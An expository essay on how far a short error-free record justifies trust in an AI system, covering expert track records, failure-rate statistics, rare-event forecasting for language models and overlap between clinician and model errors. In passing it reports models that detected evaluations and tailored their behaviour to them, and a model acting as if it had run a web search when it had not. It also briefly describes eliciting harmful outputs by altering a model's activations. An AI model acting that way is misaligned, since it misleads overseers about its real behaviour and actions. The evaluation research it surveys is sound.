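# Judging AI systems from short track records when their errors are unlike a human expert's

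## Why a track record is evidence about a human expert

People who need expert help can seldom check the expert's reasoning. Patients, clients and juries look for other signs, and one of the most natural is how the expert's earlier advice turned out. Organisations that use artificial intelligence now face a similar task. They have to decide how much work to hand over to a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, often after only a few months of use. How far they can rely on a system's record, as people do with human experts, depends on what makes a human expert's record informative.

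In an invented example, a hospital clinic uses an AI assistant that proposes diagnoses from patients' notes and test results. In the 300 cases it has handled where doctors later established the true diagnosis, it made no serious errors, meaning errors that could have harmed the patient.

### Terms

A *track record* is the checked outcomes of a person's or system's past work, together with the conditions in which the work was done. The conditions matter as much as the outcomes. A doctor who makes 300 correct diagnoses at a clinic that refers its difficult patients to a hospital has a different record from a doctor who makes 300 at that hospital. Unchecked cases are not part of the record.

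The *failure rate* is the probability that the system fails on one case drawn from a stated kind of use. It covers cases nobody has seen yet, so a record with no failures does not imply a failure rate of zero. The kind of use needs stating because the rate depends on which sorts of case arise and how often, which engineers call the *operational profile*. If one patient in ten at a clinic is a child, and one in two at a neighbouring hospital, the same assistant may have a low failure rate at the clinic and a high one at the hospital. A *failure mode* is a particular way of going wrong, such as overlooking a faint fracture or confusing two drugs with similar names. An assessor describes it by where it occurs, how visible it is and how much harm it does. Two systems with equal failure rates may have no failure modes in common.

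Predicting future cases from past ones requires an assumption, usually *exchangeability*, which means that past and future cases could swap places without changing their joint probabilities. Less formally, the order of the results doesn't matter. The assumption fails if, for example, a clinic begins to admit a new kind of patient.

A reputation is a track record that others can consult and that changes how they treat its holder, so results kept in a clinic's own files don't count as one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents and people should hand tasks to one another, describes reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. It defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent will do the task as intended, and later as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the context.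 An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still fall short of what a high-stakes task demands. The two definitions of trust fit together if the record informs the belief and the threshold is the level the belief has to reach. A hospital might then, on the same 300 cases, let the assistant sort routine referrals but keep it away from suspected cancers.

### What a layperson can know about an expert

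Plato's *Charmides* asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a sharper version of the problem, in which two putative experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide whom to believe without first becoming an expert. Goldman lists the evidence the novice might have: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

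Most of these turn out weaker than they look. The novice usually cannot judge the premises of a technical argument, and can at best notice that one side keeps answering objections while the other does not, a sign that a polished debater can fake. Counting heads has a subtler flaw, which Goldman shows with a little probability. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. The weight of that fact as evidence for H is the ratio

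P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

When Y repeats whatever X thinks, both of these probabilities equal 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, provided Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false. It counts as evidence only to the extent that Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong. Goldman calls slavish followers clones, a term that is close to literal for copies of a single AI model.

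Track records may be the novice's best evidence, he suggests, but scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing the right answers, which a novice by definition does not. His solution is that a layperson may later be able to answer a question they cannot answer now. Hardly anyone today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, an untrained person who could never have chosen the right repair or medical treatment can watch the engine start or the patient recover. Someone who keeps being right before the answer becomes plain must have some knowledge or method that the onlooker lacks. Luck is a poor explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of all those available.

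Goldman acknowledges that a novice will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in dispute, and that a juror cannot look them up. But verified experts are evidence about a wider group, because the people they train and certify plausibly share their knowledge and methods.

### When experts earn good records

A layperson can sometimes verify an expert's record, but only some fields produce records worth verifying. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes what such fields have in common. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly did not. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only in a regular environment, where what a person can observe is reliably related to what happens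 next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relations through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Research in Klein's tradition found, for example, that nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future movement.

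Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. His track record would have looked excellent to anyone who considered only the outcomes.

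Even in favourable fields, experts do some tasks well and others poorly. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found skill among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may do well with accounts receivable and much less well with indications of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. Machines can also match or outperform human experts. In a meta-analysis that Kahneman and Klein cite, mostly of studies in clinical psychology and medicine, statistical methods outperformed clinicians in 63 of 136 studies, did about equally well in 65 and did worse in 8.

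The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert judgement of political and economic events, a field where it is doubtful that events follow regular patterns. Participants rated three possible outcomes of an event on a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the project ran for almost twenty years (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). It gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Specialists struggled to predict better than experts from other fields, or better than a rule that simply extrapolated from past frequencies.

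Readers have interpreted this differently. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is an impossible task. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues dispute the more dismissive summaries of the study. They reply that it never found experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and that its main data did not bear on forecasts more than five years ahead. When they scored a small set of forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes of national borders. They admit that the samples were small and the measure of expertise crude, but the pattern again looks like fractionated expertise.

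A later experiment, a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions, bears more directly on track records. A research agency of the American intelligence services sponsored it from 2011 to 2013. The winning team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, put its top 2 per cent of forecasters each year into elite groups. Some experts whom the team consulted expected these people to fall back towards the average, as they would if they had only been lucky. They did not fall back from one year to the next, and their accuracy improved. So a scored record did identify people who went on to do well, though that record covered many questions, not a handful. Being in the elite groups may also have helped them. Tetlock and colleagues say they do not yet know how well these forecasters would have done without being given a flattering label.

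### What a person's record takes for granted

People often trust an expert after only a few good results, and this can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor has to choose among ten equally plausible diagnoses for each of five patients and gets all five right. A guesser would manage this once in 100,000 attempts, so five cases all but rule out guessing. They are much weaker evidence that the doctor has no blind spot. If the doctor goes badly wrong on one kind of patient, who turns up once in fifty cases, a run of five will contain no such patient about nine times in ten. People who stop worrying after a handful of good results are relying on background facts that make such a blind spot unlikely, or likely to be noticed in some other way.

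Training is the most obvious of these. A licensed specialist has worked for years under supervision, and examiners have tested far more than five cases could reveal. This is weaker evidence when the training is poor. Goldman points to Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials implied much more skill than practitioners had demonstrated. An AI system may have passed the same examinations, but its evaluator may not know what material the developer trained it on, or whether that material included the examination questions.

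Skills tend to come together in people. Someone who can recognise a rare metabolic disease can almost certainly read a dosage label, because medical training builds the first ability on the second. But professionals can be expert at some tasks in their field and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and warn that neither professionals nor onlookers find its boundaries easy to locate. An AI system's abilities may not be connected in this way at all, since it did not acquire them in the order humans do and it can fail on cases that any specialist would find easy.

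Human experts also tend to hesitate when they are unsure. A doctor in doubt orders another test or refers the patient, which keeps some errors out of the record and shows colleagues which cases are difficult. Kahneman and Klein count recognising anomalous cases as a mark of real expertise, and observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically decline questions outside their competence. But they also find that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, and describe finance professionals and psychotherapists whose good feedback on short-term judgements leaves them overconfident about long-term ones. An AI system may give no warning that a case is difficult, since current models, as Tomašev and colleagues note, are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong.

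When we rely on a track record, we also assume that the doctor who sees the sixth patient is the one who saw the first five and remembers them. Yet people often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each of 29 clinicians from that clinician's own past judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. An AI system may have even less continuity than a person, because its developer can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name and because long-term memory remains an unsolved research problem.

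Last, the doctor has something to lose by being wrong. Kahneman and Klein suspect that direct consequences for error help people to recognise the limits of their competence, and Tetlock and colleagues think that the penalties of a public tournament may explain why its forecasters showed so little overconfidence. But experts' interests can also bias their judgement. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI system has no licence or livelihood to protect, though designers may try to use reputation as an incentive. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation.

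The clinic's evaluator has 300 checked cases from the assistant, far more than most patients ever learn about their doctor. If a newly appointed specialist had the same record, the hospital would also consider the specialist's training and habit of referring doubtful cases, and might well stop checking. The evaluator has to ask which of these the assistant also has, and rely more on the 300 cases wherever one is missing. The evaluator must then decide what the cases show about the assistant's failure rate, and which patients and version of the software that conclusion covers.

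## What a short run of successes shows about the failure rate

The clinic's assistant has handled 300 checked cases without a serious error. The simplest way to draw a conclusion about its failure rate from that record is to assume that the chance of failure is the same in every case and that no result influences the next. The calculation also assumes that the doctors who established the true diagnoses caught every serious error. None of these assumptions is quite true of a clinic, but the calculation gives the most we could conclude from 300 clean cases alone.

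### Zero failures, and one

If the assistant fails on a fraction p of cases, it gets through one case safely with probability 1 − p, and through n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The evaluator decides how unlikely the run must be before it counts against a value of p, by convention 5 per cent, and finds the p at which a clean run has exactly that chance:

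(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 cases the upper bound on p is about 1 per cent (0.99 per cent without the approximations). An assistant that seriously failed one patient in a hundred would get through 300 cases without a serious failure only about one time in twenty.

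The clinic's 300 error-free cases are only weak evidence against low failure rates. An assistant that fails one patient in 1,000 would get through 300 cases without an error 74 per cent of the time. To rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator would need 2,995 such cases in a row.

As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, "95 per cent confidence" that the assistant's failure rate is below 1 per cent means that a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the assistant's rate is below 1 per cent. Calculating that probability requires first judging how plausible the various rates were before the trial.

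Now suppose that one of the 300 cases had gone badly wrong. The evaluator looks for the p at which the chance of seeing either no failure or one failure is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Bringing it back to 1 per cent takes 473 cases in all, with no second failure.

### Adding a prior belief

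Bayesian methods treat the failure rate as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution of its own. The assessor starts with a *prior* distribution, which describes the rates they considered plausible beforehand, and updates it on the results to get a *posterior*. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, act like failures and successes that the assessor has already seen. After k failures in n cases, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the expected failure rate is

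(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Setting a = b = 1 spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 and gives Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2). For the clinic that is 1/302, or 0.33 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, sets both parameters to one half and gives 0.17 per cent. The second estimate is half the first, though neither prior contains any information about the assistant. The choice of prior makes little difference when failures are common, but it strongly affects the estimate when there are none.

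An informative prior doesn't remove the difficulty. Salako and Zhao compare three Beta distributions as possible beliefs of three assessors: Beta(2, 20000), Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 1000). All three have an expected failure rate of 1 per 10,000. After 300 cases without a failure, the assessors' estimates still roughly agree, at 0.8 to 1 per 10,000. If one of the 300 cases is a failure, the estimates are 1.5, 1.9 and 8.5 per 10,000. The third estimate rises most because that distribution put most of its weight on extremely low rates and a little on much higher ones. Few people could say which of the three distributions matched their beliefs.

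### The least favourable prior

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that an assessor who has to supply a complete prior will add assumptions they can't justify, and that with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. They instead apply *conservative Bayesian inference* to driverless cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the conclusion is drawn from the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

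The assessor begins with a statement such as "I am 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000". Zhao and colleagues call the 1 in 10,000 the engineering goal, written ε, and the degree of belief, here 0.8, is written θ. Infinitely many probability distributions over the failure rate satisfy this statement. The assessor then chooses a claim to test, which must be weaker than the goal, for example that the failure rate is below p = 1 per cent.

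For a clean record, the least favourable distribution follows from two observations. The assessor must place 80 per cent of the probability somewhere at or below ε. A clean run supports lower rates more strongly, so the worst place for that probability is as high as the statement allows, at ε itself. The other 20 per cent can lie anywhere above ε. Any of it that fell between ε and p would help the claim, so the worst case puts it all just above p, where the claim is false but a long clean run is still as likely as possible. The prior has collapsed to two points, and Bayes' theorem gives the lowest confidence that the evidence permits:

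θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With 300 clean cases, (1 − ε)^n is 0.970 and (1 − p)^n is 0.049. An assessor who was 80 per cent sure beforehand that the assistant's failure rate is below 1 per cent can now be at least 98.8 per cent sure. One who was 20 per cent sure can now be at least 83.2 per cent sure. The same record is much weaker evidence for a stricter claim. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, the first assessor moves from 80 to 84 per cent and the second from 20 to 25. The table gives the number of clean cases needed for 95 per cent confidence, which in the first column means classical confidence.

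| Claim | No prior | 80% sure of 1 in 10,000 | 20% sure of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 157 | 436 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,731 | 4,810 |

A conservative method may require fewer cases than the classical one if the prior belief is strong, but it never supports a claim of a lower failure rate than the one in that belief. An assessor whose only belief concerns a rate of 1 in 10,000 cannot reach any confidence in 1 in 20,000, no matter how many cases pass without a failure, because that belief does not distinguish between the two rates.

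A single failure lowers confidence far more here than in the classical calculation. Suppose the assessor who was 80 per cent sure also holds that no system of this kind could fail less often than once in a million cases. After a failure, the most pessimistic assumption consistent with these beliefs puts the favourable 80 per cent at one in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, and at that rate a failure within 300 cases would be very unlikely. Confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore falls from 98.8 per cent to under 1 per cent, and recovering to 95 per cent takes about 1,070 cases in total, with no further failures. An assessor who finds this absurd presumably has further beliefs, for instance that one in a million was never realistic, and can add them as constraints if there is evidence for them.

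All of this depends on where the 80 per cent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for conventional safety software, the assessor might ask what fraction of similar systems, developed and verified to the same standard, proved free of dangerous faults over long use. Engineers cannot verify a machine-learning component in this way, but a car's designers can surround it with a simpler safety system, such as one that stops the car, and verify that system. The clinic's equivalent might be a fixed program that blocks known dangerous drug combinations and sends any patient with a listed warning sign to a doctor. Such a program justifies confidence only about the errors its designers anticipated.

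Simulation is another source for a prior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, regenerated the last reply with a new model and counted the misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual 35.2. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that its predecessor's rates would continue. An assessor could fairly base a prior on this kind of simulation, with a wide margin for error, as long as the prior doesn't rest on the same 300 cases later used to update it.

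### Cases that share a cause

The calculations so far count each case as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the 300 cases came from 30 clinics, ten from each. Patients at one clinic resemble one another, and the same staff write their notes in the same way, so if the assistant copes with one of them it will probably cope with the next. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of two cases from the same clinic. With m cases per clinic, it increases the variance of the observed failure rate by the factor

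1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is then 300/3.7, or about 81 independent cases, and by the 3/n rule the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 3.7 per cent. This is approximate because the factor describes the variance of an average, but the order of magnitude is right.

Collecting more cases at the same clinics adds little information. A hundred from each would make 3,000 cases, ten times as many, but their effective number would be only 98. One case from each of 300 independent clinics would have an effective number of 300. The evaluator also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because it contains no failures that could show clustering. The evaluator has to estimate it from other systems, or from milder errors that did occur.

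Salako and Zhao ask what happens if an assessor merely suspects that results are correlated. Their model describes a system by its failure rate and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. Suppose a system fails 1 per cent of the time. If λ equals the failure rate, the cases are independent, and the system has a 5 per cent chance of 300 successes in a row. If λ is 0.9, failures come in long bursts separated by long runs of successes, and the chance rises to 73 per cent. If λ is 1, the chance is 99 per cent, regardless of the number of cases.

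Suppose an assessor gives a 5 per cent probability to successive results being positively correlated and another 5 per cent to their being negatively correlated. The possibility of negative correlation makes no visible difference to the assessor's confidence after a run of successes. Because of the possibility of positive correlation, confidence that the system meets its target rises at first, almost exactly as it would under independence, but then peaks and falls towards zero as successes continue to accumulate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows the same pattern when the assessor can state only a partial prior.

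The theorem in that second paper can be applied to the clinic by giving the assessor who was 80 per cent sure of a 1 in 10,000 failure rate a 5 per cent suspicion that the cases are positively correlated. After 300 clean cases, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent is then 93.2 per cent instead of 98.8. It peaks just below 94 per cent before the 600th case, so it never reaches 95, and it falls to about 86 by the 10,000th.

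Good results can lower a worst-case assessor's confidence because even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 should fail eventually. After tens of thousands of cases without a failure, the assessor finds it easier to believe that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao give two examples: the test cases may all be easy, or whatever checks the answers may be missing failures. Either could happen at the clinic. It may see few difficult patients, and its doctors may accept the assistant's mistakes if they read its suggestion before settling on a diagnosis.

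Two things can stop the decline. If the assessor thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults at all, which is plausible for a simple nuclear shutdown system but not for a learned one, confidence rises towards a ceiling and stays there. A few failures can also help, because a failure followed by a long run of successes proves that results are not perfectly correlated. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, though only after many more cases. Salako and Zhao warn that testing may be futile for an assessor who begins with weak beliefs, and advise first finding evidence against the pessimistic explanations. At the clinic, that could mean having a second doctor diagnose a sample of patients without seeing the assistant's answer.

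The doubt reduces confidence less when the record is short, because the two confidence curves stay close together at first. In the clinic's example, the assessor's confidence falls only modestly, from 98.8 to 93.2 per cent, but that takes it below the usual threshold.

### Harms too rare to wait for

By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very long run of successes. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that some systems need to be so reliable that failure-free testing alone could never show in a feasible time that they are reliable enough. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse, a driverless fleet would have to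 drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a fatal accident. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this.

Zhao and colleagues recalculated the figure with their conservative method. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, and one who was 10 per cent sure would need 476 million. Good prior evidence can therefore cut the original figure by three-quarters, but 69 million miles was still more than three times the 20 million or so that Waymo, the leading operator, had driven when they wrote. For a fleet that had already had one death, and with a somewhat stricter target, their results were as high as 3.9 billion miles.

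Medical errors raise the same difficulty at a smaller scale. If an assistant advised a million patients a year and made a fatal mistake in one of every 100,000 cases, it would contribute to ten deaths a year. Ruling out that error rate would take about 300,000 checked cases without a fatal mistake.

Developers of language models face an extreme version of this problem, since they test on hundreds or thousands of queries and then serve billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to extrapolate. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that gets a safe answer on one attempt might still get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. They call this frequency the query's *elicitation probability*. Developers can estimate it by repeating the query many times or, for one particular harmful answer,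 calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Measuring it for each test query gives far more information than counting passes and failures.

The forecast concerns the worst queries. The method converts each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. If S(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

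ln(1/n) = a S(n) + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to a larger n. For example, they can use 1,000 test queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 is likely to be.

One study tested a method for forecasting rare harmful answers, mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used four models made by Anthropic, which employed several of the researchers. When the method used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates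 are the worse mistake for safety. The study also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope. The deployments in the study were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, because the answers had to be checked. Going from thousands of queries to billions extends the line well beyond the range where anyone has confirmed it. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real users may change their behaviour, as the study acknowledges.

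Work published in 2026 has mostly tried to measure rare events with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single attempt can miss. When they made each of 313 harmful requests once to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it complied with 1.6 per cent. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had complied at least once with 74 per cent. To avoid sampling on that scale, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, drew answers from that, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the unsafe one. The weights correct for the bias from sampling the unsafe version, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

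An evaluator can rarely alter a commercial product in this way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a second model by sampling from the original and repeatedly shifting effort towards half-finished answers that look more likely to end in the failure. But this still relies on the model's internal representations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) goes further and fine-tunes the model itself so that the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues becomes more accurate, though this does not necessarily lower the failure rate.

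An estimate of a very low failure rate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still look close, because both the estimate and the true rate are near zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The rule compares probabilities by ratio, can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and still gives a usable score to a method that reports exactly zero.

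The results of all these techniques still depend on which cases the evaluator samples. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts. The clinic's evaluator could run the assistant a thousand times on each of its 300 patients and learn a good deal about how it might fail them, but would learn little about how it might fail a kind of patient who was not among the 300.

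Very large samples can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is a little under 10 per cent. They suggest oversampling the conversations where trouble is most likely and correcting for the bias afterwards. They add that even this would fail if the new model had abilities that the old conversations did not require.

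## How AI errors differ from expert errors on the same cases

Comparing accuracy figures does not show whether an AI system and a human expert fail on the same cases. Suppose a clinic's doctors and its AI assistant each misdiagnose one patient in ten. If they fail on the same patients, the assistant's second opinion would never correct a doctor's mistake. If they never fail on the same patient, every misdiagnosis produces a disagreement that someone can investigate.

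People often call AI errors alien, or surprisingly human, without saying what they are comparing. An AI system and a person might fail on the same cases or different ones, and they might make the same kinds of mistakes or different kinds. The system might err without the signs that usually warn of a human mistake, such as hesitation. Its errors might also be independent of those made by other copies, other models and the people working beside it, or correlated with them. Researchers who seem to disagree have often measured different things.

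### Four outcomes for every case

When a clinician and a model diagnose the same patient, there are four possible outcomes: both are right, both are wrong, only the clinician is wrong, or only the model is wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital count these outcomes on its own cases before it adopts a language model. The clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the model's. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both answers against a reference diagnosis. The model might have helped the patient in cases where only the clinician was wrong. Cases where only the model was wrong show what the hospital would risk by letting it take over diagnosis. When both are wrong, neither can serve as a check on the other.

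Their worked example is an invented audit of 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% | 90.5% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Total | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

If the errors were independent, the model and the clinician would both be wrong on about seven of the thousand cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%). In the audit, both were wrong on 15, which is 2.1 times as many. The model is wrong on 6.6 per cent of the cases the clinician gets right and on 15.8 per cent of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong. It is still right on 80 of those 95 cases.

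*Error consistency* condenses the table into one number. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image-recognition programs with people. They took Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between two raters, and applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases that the two both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, c_obs is 0.845 + 0.015 = 0.860, and c_exp is 0.905 × 0.925 + 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.844. Kappa is therefore 0.016/0.156, or about 0.10. A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, 1 means the two fail on exactly the same cases, and a negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

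Although kappa is only 0.10 in this audit, the model and the clinician share more than twice the expected number of errors. With these two error rates, kappa can range only from −0.09 to 0.87, reaching the maximum if the clinician also missed every case the model got wrong. An evaluator who worries about patients missed by both the model and the clinician also needs the count of shared errors. Kappa is zero whenever one of the two has made no errors, so the clinic's 300 cases without a serious error give no information about whether the assistant and the doctors share blind spots.

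Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement. Imagine a patient with a blood clot in the lung. If the doctor writes pneumonia and the assistant writes heart attack, kappa counts a match, though anyone comparing the two answers would see that at least one must be wrong. If both write pneumonia, nobody has a reason to look again. For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues keep the form of kappa but work from the probability that each model assigns to each option. Their c_obs is the probability that the two models would pick the same option. If the models give the right option average probabilities p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, agreement by chance is

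p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

If two models each score 80 per cent on four-option questions, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they should choose the same answer 65.3 per cent of the time (0.64 + 0.04/3). The expected agreement under error consistency is 68 per cent, because that measure also counts cases where both models are wrong but choose different answers.

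Such an audit needs more cases than most hospitals could check. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. In their audit the limit is 0.855 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the shared-error rate runs from 0.9 to 2.5 per cent. The model fails because the whole interval is above the limit. To pass, the whole interval has to be below it. A clinician and a model with the same error rates, but whose errors really are independent, should produce about seven shared errors in 1,000 cases, yet they pass only if the audit finds two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. When the interval contains the limit, the hospital has to check more cases or restrict the model's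 use. Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-way count for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on a hospital's own cases.

### How much the failures overlap

Assuming that different systems' errors are independent is a poor default, as software engineers found decades ago. In an experiment that Amodei and colleagues cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others for every program.

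The same reasoning applies to a doctor and an assistant. Let h be the chance that the doctor fails on a given case and a the chance that the assistant does, with both varying from case to case. Even if neither influences the other, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen case is

mean(h) × mean(a) + covariance(h, a).

Suppose that a doctor and an AI assistant each find nine cases in ten routine, with a 2 per cent chance of failure, and one in ten hard, with a 50 per cent chance. Each then fails on 6.8 per cent of cases. If the same cases are hard for both, they fail together on 2.5 per cent of cases. If the assistant's hard cases are all routine for the doctor, they fail together on only 0.23 per cent. Accuracy figures would not show this elevenfold difference in shared errors, because they are the same in both situations.

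Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition programs of the time tended to make errors on different pictures than people did. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. People and programs were each right about 96 per cent of the time on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so the experiments also used distorted pictures. On pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another, two people had an average kappa of 0.33, while a person and a standard program had about 0.07. On line drawings, two programs with different designs reached 0.79. More accurate programs did not make errors more like people's on either kind of picture, but they did on silhouettes. Goel and colleagues cite later work in which programs trained on more data made more human-like errors, so the gap may be partly specific to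 that generation of programs.

The medical evidence is mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, which compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases. The physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. A doctor and a model should therefore catch more of each other's mistakes than two models would. But Amoei and colleagues also cite a study of breast-cancer screening in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for the AI.

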